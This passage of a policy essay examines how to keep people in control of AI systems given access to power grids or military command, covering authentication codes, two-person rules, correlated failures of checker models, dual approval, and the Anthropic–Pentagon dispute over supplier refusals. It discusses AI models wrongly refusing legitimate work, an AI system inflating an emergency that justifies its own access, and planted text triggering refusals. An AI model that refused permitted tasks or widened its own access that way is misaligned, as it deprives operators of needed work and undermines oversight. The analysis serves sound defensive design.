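To authenticate an order, the recipient checks it against a secret that only a genuine sender should have. On a digital network, the sender's equipment can compute a short code from the message and a secret key. If anyone changes a word, the code no longer matches the message. This would make request (d), for relaying launch orders, somewhat less dangerous, provided the AI system never held the key. Crews could then detect a forged or garbled order, but not one that the system never delivered.

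Coded locks apply the same idea to the weapon itself. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were mounted on allied aircraft and guarded by very few Americans. The locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher command, which a thief or rogue crew would lack. Later versions also lock out anyone who enters too many wrong codes. Armed drones could have a similar lock, with people issuing the codes over a channel that the AI system coordinating the drones cannot use.

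The two-person rule keeps anyone from handling or launching a nuclear weapon alone. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must each verify the order, then turn their keys at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to operate both. A second launch centre normally has to do the same before the missiles launch.

In the United States, this rule applies to carrying out an order to use nuclear weapons, not to the president's decision to give one. The president may consult advisers, but none of them, including the defence secretary, has a veto. The two officers at the end of the chain of command confirm that the order is genuine but have no say in whether it is wise. Anyone who proposes "nuclear-style" control of AI therefore has to say which part of nuclear practice they mean, because a force could copy every key and code and still have a single point of failure at the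 top.

In October 2010, an equipment fault at a base in Wyoming accidentally tested containment. It disrupted communications between launch crews and 50 nuclear missiles, about a ninth of the country's land-based arsenal, for most of an hour. The other squadrons, the submarines and the bombers kept working.

### Refusing an order from the top

Checks on the order itself are the least developed of the three. Some critics want to limit the president's authority directly. In an article recommended by Berlinski in *REMINDER*, the nuclear policy analyst Joe Cirincione has argued that no president should have absolute authority to launch.

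When control is not divided, the remaining check is refusal. According to *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026), military doctrine requires officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but has no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force eventually discharged him. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told senators that he would not have carried out an illegal nuclear order. When a senator asked what would have happened next, he said he didn't know.

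A good reason to keep the grounds for refusal narrow is that officers who could veto any order they thought unwise would themselves hold the power that a coup seeks. The historian Kori Schake holds that soldiers may only carry out civilian orders faithfully or resign, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why the U.S. Military Has Never Threatened Civilian Governance*. One of her tests of healthy civil-military relations is whether the military will carry out policies it disagrees with. Torges's criterion of legality avoids much of the problem of an officer veto, but it lets through orders that are lawful but reckless.

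Engineers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. According to Lebanon24, Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, proposes two ways to build legal and constitutional rules into military AI. The Pentagon could add operating instructions to existing models, or work with AI companies on a framework for training models specifically for military use. The second option is more ambitious and probably harder for an operator to undo.

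But machine refusal differs from the human kind. A thousand soldiers judge an order separately, and some may refuse while others obey. A thousand copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse, so whoever writes the rules for refusal, or hacks them, controls the whole force's response. (Whether the supplier should hold that power is the subject of the next section.)

### Why two copies of one model are a weak check

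Suppose that a checker misses 1 bad order in 100. Of 10,000 bad orders, it lets through 100. A second checker with the same miss rate, whose errors are independent, catches 99 of those, so only 1 in 10,000 gets past both:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses are shared, because some orders fool both. The shared misses alone let through 50 of the 10,000. The chance that both miss an order is then

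0.005 + (0.005 × 0.005) ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. The second checker has halved the risk instead of dividing it by 100. Adding more checkers of the same kind barely helps:

| Share of misses that all checkers have in common | Bad orders that pass two checkers | Bad orders that pass three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | about 1 in 925 | about 1 in 1,000 |
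| 50% | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If one copy of a model proposes opening a breaker and another copy checks the proposal, they are likely to share a large portion of their failures because they have the same training. An attacker who finds an input that fools one can expect it to fool the other.

Copies of the same model won't always agree. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions* describes an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical prompts, even with the temperature at zero. A second copy can therefore catch some random errors, and disagreement between the copies is a useful warning. Agreement is much less informative, because the copies have the same gaps in knowledge.

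Using different software helps less than one might hope, because separately developed systems can fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Students had written the versions separately from the same specification. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than chance would explain. Language models from different companies also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found on one set of test results that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call dependence on shared models "algorithmic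 monoculture" and warn that it removes the variety of thinking that would expose what those models miss.

A less accurate checker can add more protection than a second copy of the model if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the model misses 1 bad order in 100 and an officer misses 1 in 10. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1 in 1,000, whereas two copies of the model that share half their misses would miss 1 in 200. But the officer has to examine the evidence herself. If half the time she accepts the model's answer without looking at the evidence, she will miss 55% of the bad orders it misses, and about 1 in 180 will get through. Automation bias makes that likely, so she should record her own judgement before she sees the model's.

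People who work separately can also rely on the same false report. In spring 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes that CNN revealed the incident in September. If a planner, a lawyer and a commander had all approved the boarding based on that report, their three approvals would have counted as only one check. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend a response, so the officer sees three consistent documents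 about a strike that never happened.

### Separate regions and dual approval on a power grid

A utility could contain failures by dividing its network into four regions, each with its own AI account, credentials and gateway (the separate equipment that blocks forbidden commands). If an intruder has a 1% chance of capturing any given account during an attack, a utility with one account for the whole grid has a 1% chance of losing control everywhere. With four accounts that fail independently, the chance of losing at least one region rises to about 4%, but the chance of losing all four falls to 1 in 100 million.

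That benefit disappears if all four accounts depend on the same vulnerable model or update. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon’s freezer mystery holds a warning about military AI* reports that refrigeration failed at military bases across the United States from 26 August 2026, and that all the store's freezers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona went into defrost mode overnight. The freezers were spread across many places but failed at about the same time. Backups can also fail along with the systems they replace. Before the August 2003 blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, an Ohio utility's alarm software stalled. The server running it failed, the work passed to a backup, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

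Regions with separate credentials still share power lines. If the AI system in one region opens the wrong breaker, the diverted power may overload a line in the next. Protective relays and plans for isolating a damaged region are therefore still needed. Permanently isolating regions would go too far, because they need each other's power. Texas, which has few links to neighbouring grids, could import little electricity during a severe winter storm in February 2021. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* reports that May 2026 guidance on AI agents from cybersecurity agencies in five allied countries recommends putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Shared power lines make a grid both more efficient and more resilient, so engineers should separate the controls but keep the lines connected.

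For request (b), dual approval would require two people to agree before the AI system gets control of the breakers. In the invented authorisation, the shift manager signs alone and the regulator's duty officer is told. Also requiring the duty officer's consent would guard against a panicked or compromised manager, especially if the duty officer checks the situation by telephoning a substation instead of reading the same control-room screen. Either of them should be able to end the access alone, and the system should then stop at the next safe point.

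The rules could require two people to approve a switching command only if the breaker serves a hospital or a main transmission line. If the gateway enforces 150 seconds between commands, a 30-second check by a second operator fits easily.

### Delay, blocked orders and resistance from commanders

Each additional approver can also block a good order, by mistake or because nobody can reach them. Suppose that approvers make independent errors, each accepting 1 bad order in 100 and blocking 2 good ones in 100:

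| Rule | Bad orders accepted | Good orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| Both of two | 1 in 10,000 | about 4 in 100 |
| Any two of three | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 840 |

Letting any two of three people approve does better than a single approver on both counts, and one person's absence can't block approval. But it gives an attacker more pairs of people to deceive, and it requires a third qualified person. Leaders who fear losing contact may instead delegate authority in advance, which weakens the second check when it is most needed.

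Separate approval takes a great deal of staff time at the pace of recent campaigns. According to War on the Rocks, Project Maven has a claimed capacity of 5,000 targets in a single day. If a second officer spent ten minutes on each, the checks alone would take 833 hours, or more than 100 officers working eight-hour shifts. Forces unwilling to supply that many officers will get a much less thorough check. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* cites reports of targeting decisions that took as little as 20 seconds, in which people in practice only confirmed that the target was male.

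A check also becomes less effective when people have to repeat it often. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, had to restart it so often after meaningless error messages that they stopped treating the messages as warnings. The machine gave six patients overdoses, and three died, according to an opinion article in Military Times, *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026). A second approval is therefore best kept for a few decisions with large consequences, such as giving an AI system write access or widening its list of targets.

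Some officers prefer to concentrate responsibility. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* argues for organising AI agents into units under human commanders who own every authority and risk. This makes clear who is to blame, which matters, but the commander's account remains a single point of failure.

Torges expects commanders to accept authentication and containment readily, because both protect their control from outsiders. They tend to resist checks on their own orders, although such checks usually need their agreement. Nuclear history suggests they may resist locks as well. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command once set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that it couldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Legislators can impose a check against a commander's wishes, but doing so is difficult once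 the commander is used to deciding alone. Since 2016, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a bill to stop presidents from using nuclear weapons first without a declaration of war, and it has not passed. No official yet has a settled right to decide alone to give an AI system control of a power grid, so requiring two signatures would meet less resistance now than after the first emergency.

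## Whether the AI supplier may refuse

The company that builds an AI model may refuse to let a government use it for some purposes. Leaders can often replace officers in their own forces who act as a check on them, but the company is harder to replace. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for two purposes, and the two have been in court since March.

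### Anthropic's two exclusions

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

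In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

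Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, emailed Amodei about the contract language, saying "we are very close here".

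### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to go to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on 26 March against Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the older law. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

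The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

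| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on defence procurement | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term |
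| Lack of advance notice | Violated the company's right to due process | Harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to object and failed |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

The courts disagreed less about the facts than their rulings suggest. Lin found no reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and the appeals court did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". But the majority held that, under the 2018 law, the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

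Lin also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. This ruled out Michael's main fear, that the company might disable Claude during an operation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court still upheld the designation because Anthropic could build restrictions into Claude through training. The Pentagon will want new versions, and each may add restrictions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

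There was little evidence for that worry. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency. This is probably the incident Lin describes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

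The other evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Neither incident involved a weapon. However, the appeals court considered only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, and courts rarely rule against the government on national security.

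Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at subversion and deception, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

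### Removing Claude from government systems

Some civilian offices dropped Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Staff at these offices mostly used Claude as a tool they opened when they wanted it.

The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products. The campaign against Iran began the day after Trump's order, and press reports say US forces used Claude in it. Contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the government, and their trade associations told Lin's court that members would have to re-engineer those products. Mondaq gives 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic. On 19 October, Steptoe still expected the department to press contractors to remove the company's products, which suggests that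 some hadn't finished.

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were adopting a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying it around April. The NSA was still using it in June, according to Breaking Defense.

Officials chose the 180-day figure and lawsuits complicated the work, so it doesn't show how long removal has to take. Still, the president and the defence secretary both wanted Claude removed, and they had half a year to do it. Officials who fall out with a supplier during a six-hour emergency won't be able to switch to another supplier's system unless they have already installed and tested it.

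### What a supplier can block

"Refusal" can mean four things, with very different effects in a crisis:

| How the supplier refuses | When it takes effect | Effect in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A contract term excludes a use | When both sides sign | None, if officials decide to break the contract |
| Training makes the model decline a task | When someone asks for it | The task stops, sometimes because the model has misread it |
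| The supplier switches the model off remotely | Whenever the supplier chooses | Every task stops, including those the supplier approves of |
| The supplier withholds the next version | Months later | None at first; the old version slowly falls behind |

Anthropic had no remote switch for Claude Gov, and Lin described its two exclusions as "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technically. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. In practice, an officer who tried to use Claude for a forbidden purpose might have met a refusal from the model and might have faced a lawsuit later.

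A power company could be in a weaker position than the Pentagon. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, whereas the safeguard on Claude Gov only records risk scores that Anthropic can't see. Under request (b), for control of the grid's breakers, the commercial safeguards could block legitimate defensive work, and an intruder might plant text designed to trigger a refusal. A utility should find out which filters its version has, and test them on realistic attacks, before it relies on the system.

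### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June 2026, directs all national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether approval would also permit a company to prevent a system's use, or to disable or degrade it. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), implies that approval would permit disabling and degrading.

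The memorandum is about what a company is able to do, whatever it intends. Agencies may meet the requirement through contract clauses "or other means", but a clause can only forbid a company from using a remote switch. To be sure that no switch exists, an agency must run its own copy of the model on machines the supplier can't reach. This is a sensible rule for any system with write access, because a hacker could also find the switch.

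It is less clear whether the memorandum forbids trained refusals. A model that declines a task could be said to "prevent use", but the same paragraph requires AI systems to operate in accordance with the law, and a model that declined a plainly unlawful order would be meeting that requirement.

Agencies must also direct the termination of contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. The memorandum doesn't define this phrase, though a single refusal would hardly qualify. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense notes that a waiver could cover the NSA's use of Mythos, so the government could keep using a supplier it says it can't trust.

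The memorandum also tells agencies to bring in models from several companies more quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as the government's hedge against depending on any one company.

Civil liberties groups have a different complaint. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's treatment of constitutional rights as "lip service". The memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance, but if suppliers can no longer forbid the use of their systems for mass surveillance, that prohibition depends on the agencies' own reading of the law.

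### Elected officials or the supplier

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say over who runs an AI company. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their equipment will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This uncertainty grows with the number of suppliers. If a force used six companies' models and each had its own exclusions, a planner would have to check six sets of rules, and the fastest available model might be one whose contract excludes the planned use.

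This argument relies heavily on the word "lawful". In a secret programme, the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful, and courts may not correct them for years, if ever. Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic shows how far a government decision can depart from the law. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the order, but companies were subject to it for almost a month before Lin blocked it.

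Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A developer who has watched thousands of training and test runs may well know of a weakness that the customer's own tests missed. But this is a reason for a temporary exclusion, which should end when someone shows that a newer model is reliable enough. Amodei also objected to mass surveillance, arguing that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that objection would apply even to a perfectly reliable model.

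The other argument for letting the supplier refuse is that it may be the last party able to do so. If AI systems replace the soldiers who might have questioned an unlawful order, and the president appoints everyone who supervises those systems, a company outside the chain of command is a useful check. But it is a crude check, because one executive's decision could affect every copy of the model at once, and that executive may be protecting the company's reputation or revenue.

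Competition between suppliers weakens the check further. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January memo requires the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so suppliers are now likely to differ mainly in their models and the safeguards around them. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he runs OpenAI's main rival. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, so opinion inside those companies is more divided than their contracts suggest.

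I think each side is partly right, and that suppliers should be able to refuse a use before signing a contract but not in the middle of an operation. Refusing before signing gives the government useful information about the model and leaves it free to buy another. Refusing during an operation may lead to deaths, and the supplier usually knows less about the situation than the officers do. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

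The September ruling makes refusing in advance much riskier. Henderson wrote that the contractor who replaces Anthropic will have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A company in that position has a strong reason to keep quiet about its model's weaknesses, which officials need to know about before they connect the model to anything.

### An agreement that makes the emergency call unnecessary

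An attack is the worst time to discuss an exclusion. Anthropic and the administration's sources still disagree about whether Amodei, asked about a missile attack, said the Pentagon should check with the company first. Michael made a similar claim in a court declaration, saying that on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

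Whoever is right, the claim raises a real problem with offering exceptions on request. A supplier that does this to be flexible creates a need for somebody to ask, which a firm exclusion does not, because the answer is already no. If the request comes while a missile is in flight, approval may come too late, even from a supplier that always grants it.

The two sides can settle most of the likely questions in the contract. For emergency access, it might look like this:

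| Question in the crisis | Answer in the contract |
|---|---|
| May officials use the model for this? | Yes or no, from a list of named uses such as missile defence |
| What if the use is not on the list? | The model may read data and advise, but gets no write access |
| Can the supplier change or stop the model? | No; the customer holds a tested copy, and the supplier gives a year's notice before ending support |
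| Will the model refuse a legitimate task? | Both sides have tested it on realistic requests and know how often it does |
| Who knows this version's weaknesses? | An engineer on call, who can give information but not permission |
| Who settles a dispute over a use? | An independent reviewer, after the emergency |

Having an engineer on call preserves the most valuable part of the supplier's argument. She can warn the control room that this version of the AI handles a certain kind of false meter reading badly, and the shift manager can decide what to do. The control room doesn't have to wait for her if she doesn't answer.

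Wrongful refusals are easier to test for than grave harm, because a refusal shows up immediately. If a system handled 300 different requests without a wrongful refusal, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that its rate of wrongful refusals is below about 1%. A new version would have to pass the same test.

How much a refusal matters depends on whether people can still do the work. In the earlier break-even example for grid control, the gain from access (g) was 0.3 and officials could accept a chance of grave harm of up to 12%, a limit that shrinks in proportion to g. If the model refuses to help in one real emergency in ten, g falls to 0.27 and the limit to 10.8%, which is a small change. But suppose the operators have lost practice, so that a refusal leaves them 50 percentage points more likely to fail than if they had never had the system. The net gain is then

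0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.22,

and the limit drops to 8.8%. The Pentagon's fear that a system might "fail to engage" is therefore most serious where a force has let its older methods lapse. Keeping those methods in practice also protects it against power cuts, hackers and ordinary software faults, which no contract with a supplier can rule out.

Officials can break a contract, and if the supplier can't see how they use the model, it may never find out. A ban on mass surveillance or on relaying launch orders would then work only if the officials it is meant to restrain chose to obey it. Giving the supplier access to secret logs would solve this but create a security risk. An inspector general or a court-appointed reviewer with the right clearance could read them instead, and tell the supplier only whether the government had kept to the terms.

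## What emergency powers teach about temporary grants

If officials renew six hours of access every six hours, the access is in effect permanent. Governments have granted temporary powers for more than two thousand years, and constitutional lawyers have long argued about how to end them. Their proposals are mostly about detention, censorship and military rule, so they need some adapting for AI access to equipment such as circuit breakers. But with AI access too, it matters who decides that an emergency exists and who decides that it is over.

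### Rome and constitutional dictatorship

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could propose that the two consuls, who headed the government, appoint a dictator. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes the limits on the office. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself. The dictator had vast military and police powers, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. He had to leave office after six months, and nobody could renew his term. Rome had about 90 dictators in 300 years, and none broke the six-month rule.

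Later Roman generals broke the traditional time limit on dictatorships. Sulla became dictator without a fixed term in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Each had an army that was loyal to him personally, so nobody could enforce the limit. Similarly, a time limit on an AI system's access is much more reliable when separate equipment enforces it than when the system has only agreed to obey it.

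The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter took Rome as his starting point. Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship*, first published in 1948, argued that no government can survive if it rules out dictatorship when the nation's life is at stake. He wanted democracies to concentrate power lawfully and temporarily, and set 11 conditions. These are the most useful for AI access:

- a government should do this only if it is necessary to preserve the state and its constitutional order;
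- the people who will hold the power should not decide when it begins or when it ends;
- the government should provide for the end before it begins;
- no measure should be permanent in character or effect;
- afterwards, the government should return as completely as possible to earlier conditions.

In the hypothetical authorisation of request (b), for control of the grid's breakers, the shift manager signs for a system she will then supervise, rather like a consul appointing himself dictator. Rossiter would probably want the regulator's duty officer to consent as well. His ban on permanent effects is harder to satisfy, because the system's connection to the grid and the operators' new habits remain after the credentials expire.

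### Schmitt and who declares the emergency

The German jurist Carl Schmitt doubted that law could contain emergencies in this way. In *Dictatorship* (1926), he defined dictatorship as state power used without legal constraints to overcome an abnormal situation. His best-known sentence, from *Political Theology* (1922), is "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", where the exception is an extreme emergency that the law has not anticipated. Philosophy Now's *Carl Schmitt (1888–1985)* places this sentence at the centre of his attack on liberal faith in the rule of law. In a passage quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *Carl Schmitt and the Question of Competence* (2008), Schmitt adds that a constitution can at most indicate who may act in such an emergency.

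Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and his theory suited a government that wanted no limits on its power. After a fire at the parliament building that year, Germany's president used his emergency powers to issue a decree suspending basic civil liberties, which stayed in force until 1945. But Schmitt may still be right about who decides, even if his conclusion about law is wrong.

Applied to AI access, his point shows a danger in request (a), for reading grid data and advising. If the control room relies on the AI system to say how serious the attack is, and then uses that assessment to justify giving it control of the breakers, the system has in effect helped to declare the emergency that justifies its own access. This could happen without any scheming, since an unintentional overestimate would have the same effect. The evidence for an emergency should therefore come from people or instruments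 independent of the system, such as staff telephoning from the substations.

Schmitt is less convincing about what rules can do. A gateway that accepts commands for only 40 breakers will reject a command for any other breaker, no matter who has declared an emergency. A powerful enough official could order engineers to replace the gateway, but this would take time, and the engineers could object.

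### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, wanted governments to be able to reassure a frightened public without keeping extraordinary powers. Under his plan, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session, or for at most two weeks if it was not. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority voted to continue it for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60% of the votes, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

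Legislators who fear looking weak can vote for the emergency at first and against it later. Ackerman used a civil liberties scorecard for the US House of Representatives to check whether enough of them might do so. He found that 115 of the 435 members had sided with civil libertarians on at least 80% of the issues. In a full House, 88 votes would be enough to deny the government an 80% majority.

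Ackerman also saw that making votes harder to win would give the government a stronger reason to hide its mistakes. He would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees, along with immediate access to all documents. Control room staff who have to justify each renewal may likewise be tempted to leave near misses out of their reports, so the people who approve renewals should read the logs themselves.

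Renewing an AI system's access could require a rising number of approvers instead of rising majorities. Suppose, using invented figures, that each approver independently renews an unnecessary grant 90% of the time and a necessary one 98% of the time. One rule requires a single approver for every renewal, while the other requires one for the first renewal, two for the second, and so on.

| | Unnecessary grant survives | Necessary grant survives |
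|---|---|---|
| 4 renewals, one approver each time | 66% | 92% |
| 4 renewals, rising number | 35% | 82% |
| 10 renewals, one approver each time | 35% | 82% |
| 10 renewals, rising number | 0.3% | 33% |

The rising number ends almost every unnecessary grant within ten renewals, but it also ends two-thirds of the necessary ones. That is acceptable only if the control room can manage without the system by then.

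Some lawyers reject a separate regime for emergencies. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) criticises the fashionable talk of leaving the constitution behind in times of grave peril. A similar worry applies to AI access, because officials may be more willing to use an emergency procedure if it is well designed.

### Gross and breaking the rule openly

*Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) raises the concern that people get used to emergency powers and that courts' rulings in a crisis remain as precedents. Gross proposes that governments keep the ordinary rules unchanged. An official who believes that only an illegal act can save the public may commit it, but must admit it openly. The public then decides whether to ratify the act or hold the official to account. This avoids stretching the law to fit the case, and the risk of punishment discourages officials from acting lightly.

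Gross's proposal answers the objection that an absolute ban on request (d), for relaying launch orders, might one day forbid the only way to prevent a catastrophe. In that case, an official could still take the forbidden step and answer for it afterwards, so the government would not need a waiver that every later official could use.

The public may judge the act by its result, so a reckless official who was lucky could become a hero and inspire others. After a nuclear launch, there may also be nobody left to ratify the act. It would be safer never to build the link between the AI system and the launch network, even though this also stops an official with good reasons for breaking the ban.

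### Posner and Vermeule's case for deference

Posner and Vermeule (2003) argue in *Accommodating Emergencies* that courts should not enforce constitutional rules as strictly in an emergency as at other times, because deference to the executive lets it act quickly and decisively. They accept that deference also allows violations of rights, but consider these more tolerable when the stakes are higher.

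The law professor Stephen Holmes objects that rules are most useful in a crisis, because an executive without them makes worse choices. He points to hospital emergency rooms, where staff follow protocols because haste leads to mistakes. *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* (Posner, 2013) takes up this objection. Posner and his co-author had replied earlier, in *The Scope of Deference* (Opinio Juris, 2007), that nobody can foresee the next emergency well enough to write good rules for it. They also denied wanting a presidential dictatorship, and wrote that nobody was arguing for either end of a scale from 0 (pure executive government) to 100 (pure legislative government).

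Their argument supports deferring to the shift manager on some points. She knows more than any judge about which breakers are opening tonight and can decide faster, but she doesn't know more than the test engineers about how often the AI system fails. Reviewers could reasonably defer to her on whether the emergency required action, while insisting on the limits and test results that the utility settled in advance.

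*Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, recommends that judges check the relevant facts and stop deferring to officials who appear to be lying about an emergency or grossly exaggerating it. For the grid, a reviewer could make the same kind of check using readings from the substation meters.

### Fifty emergencies at once

American presidents get most of their emergency powers from Congress, not the constitution (Goitein 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). In 1973 a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in effect, including a banking emergency from 1933, according to Little in an article for History. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can vote to end it sooner.

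Fifty years later, many more emergencies are in effect. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. About 51 were still in force, and half of those were roughly eight years old or more. Twelve had lasted at least 20 years, and the oldest, over Iran, dated from November 1979. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a slightly lower total. An exact count is difficult because presidents sometimes neither renew nor formally end an emergency, as with the 2009 swine flu emergency.

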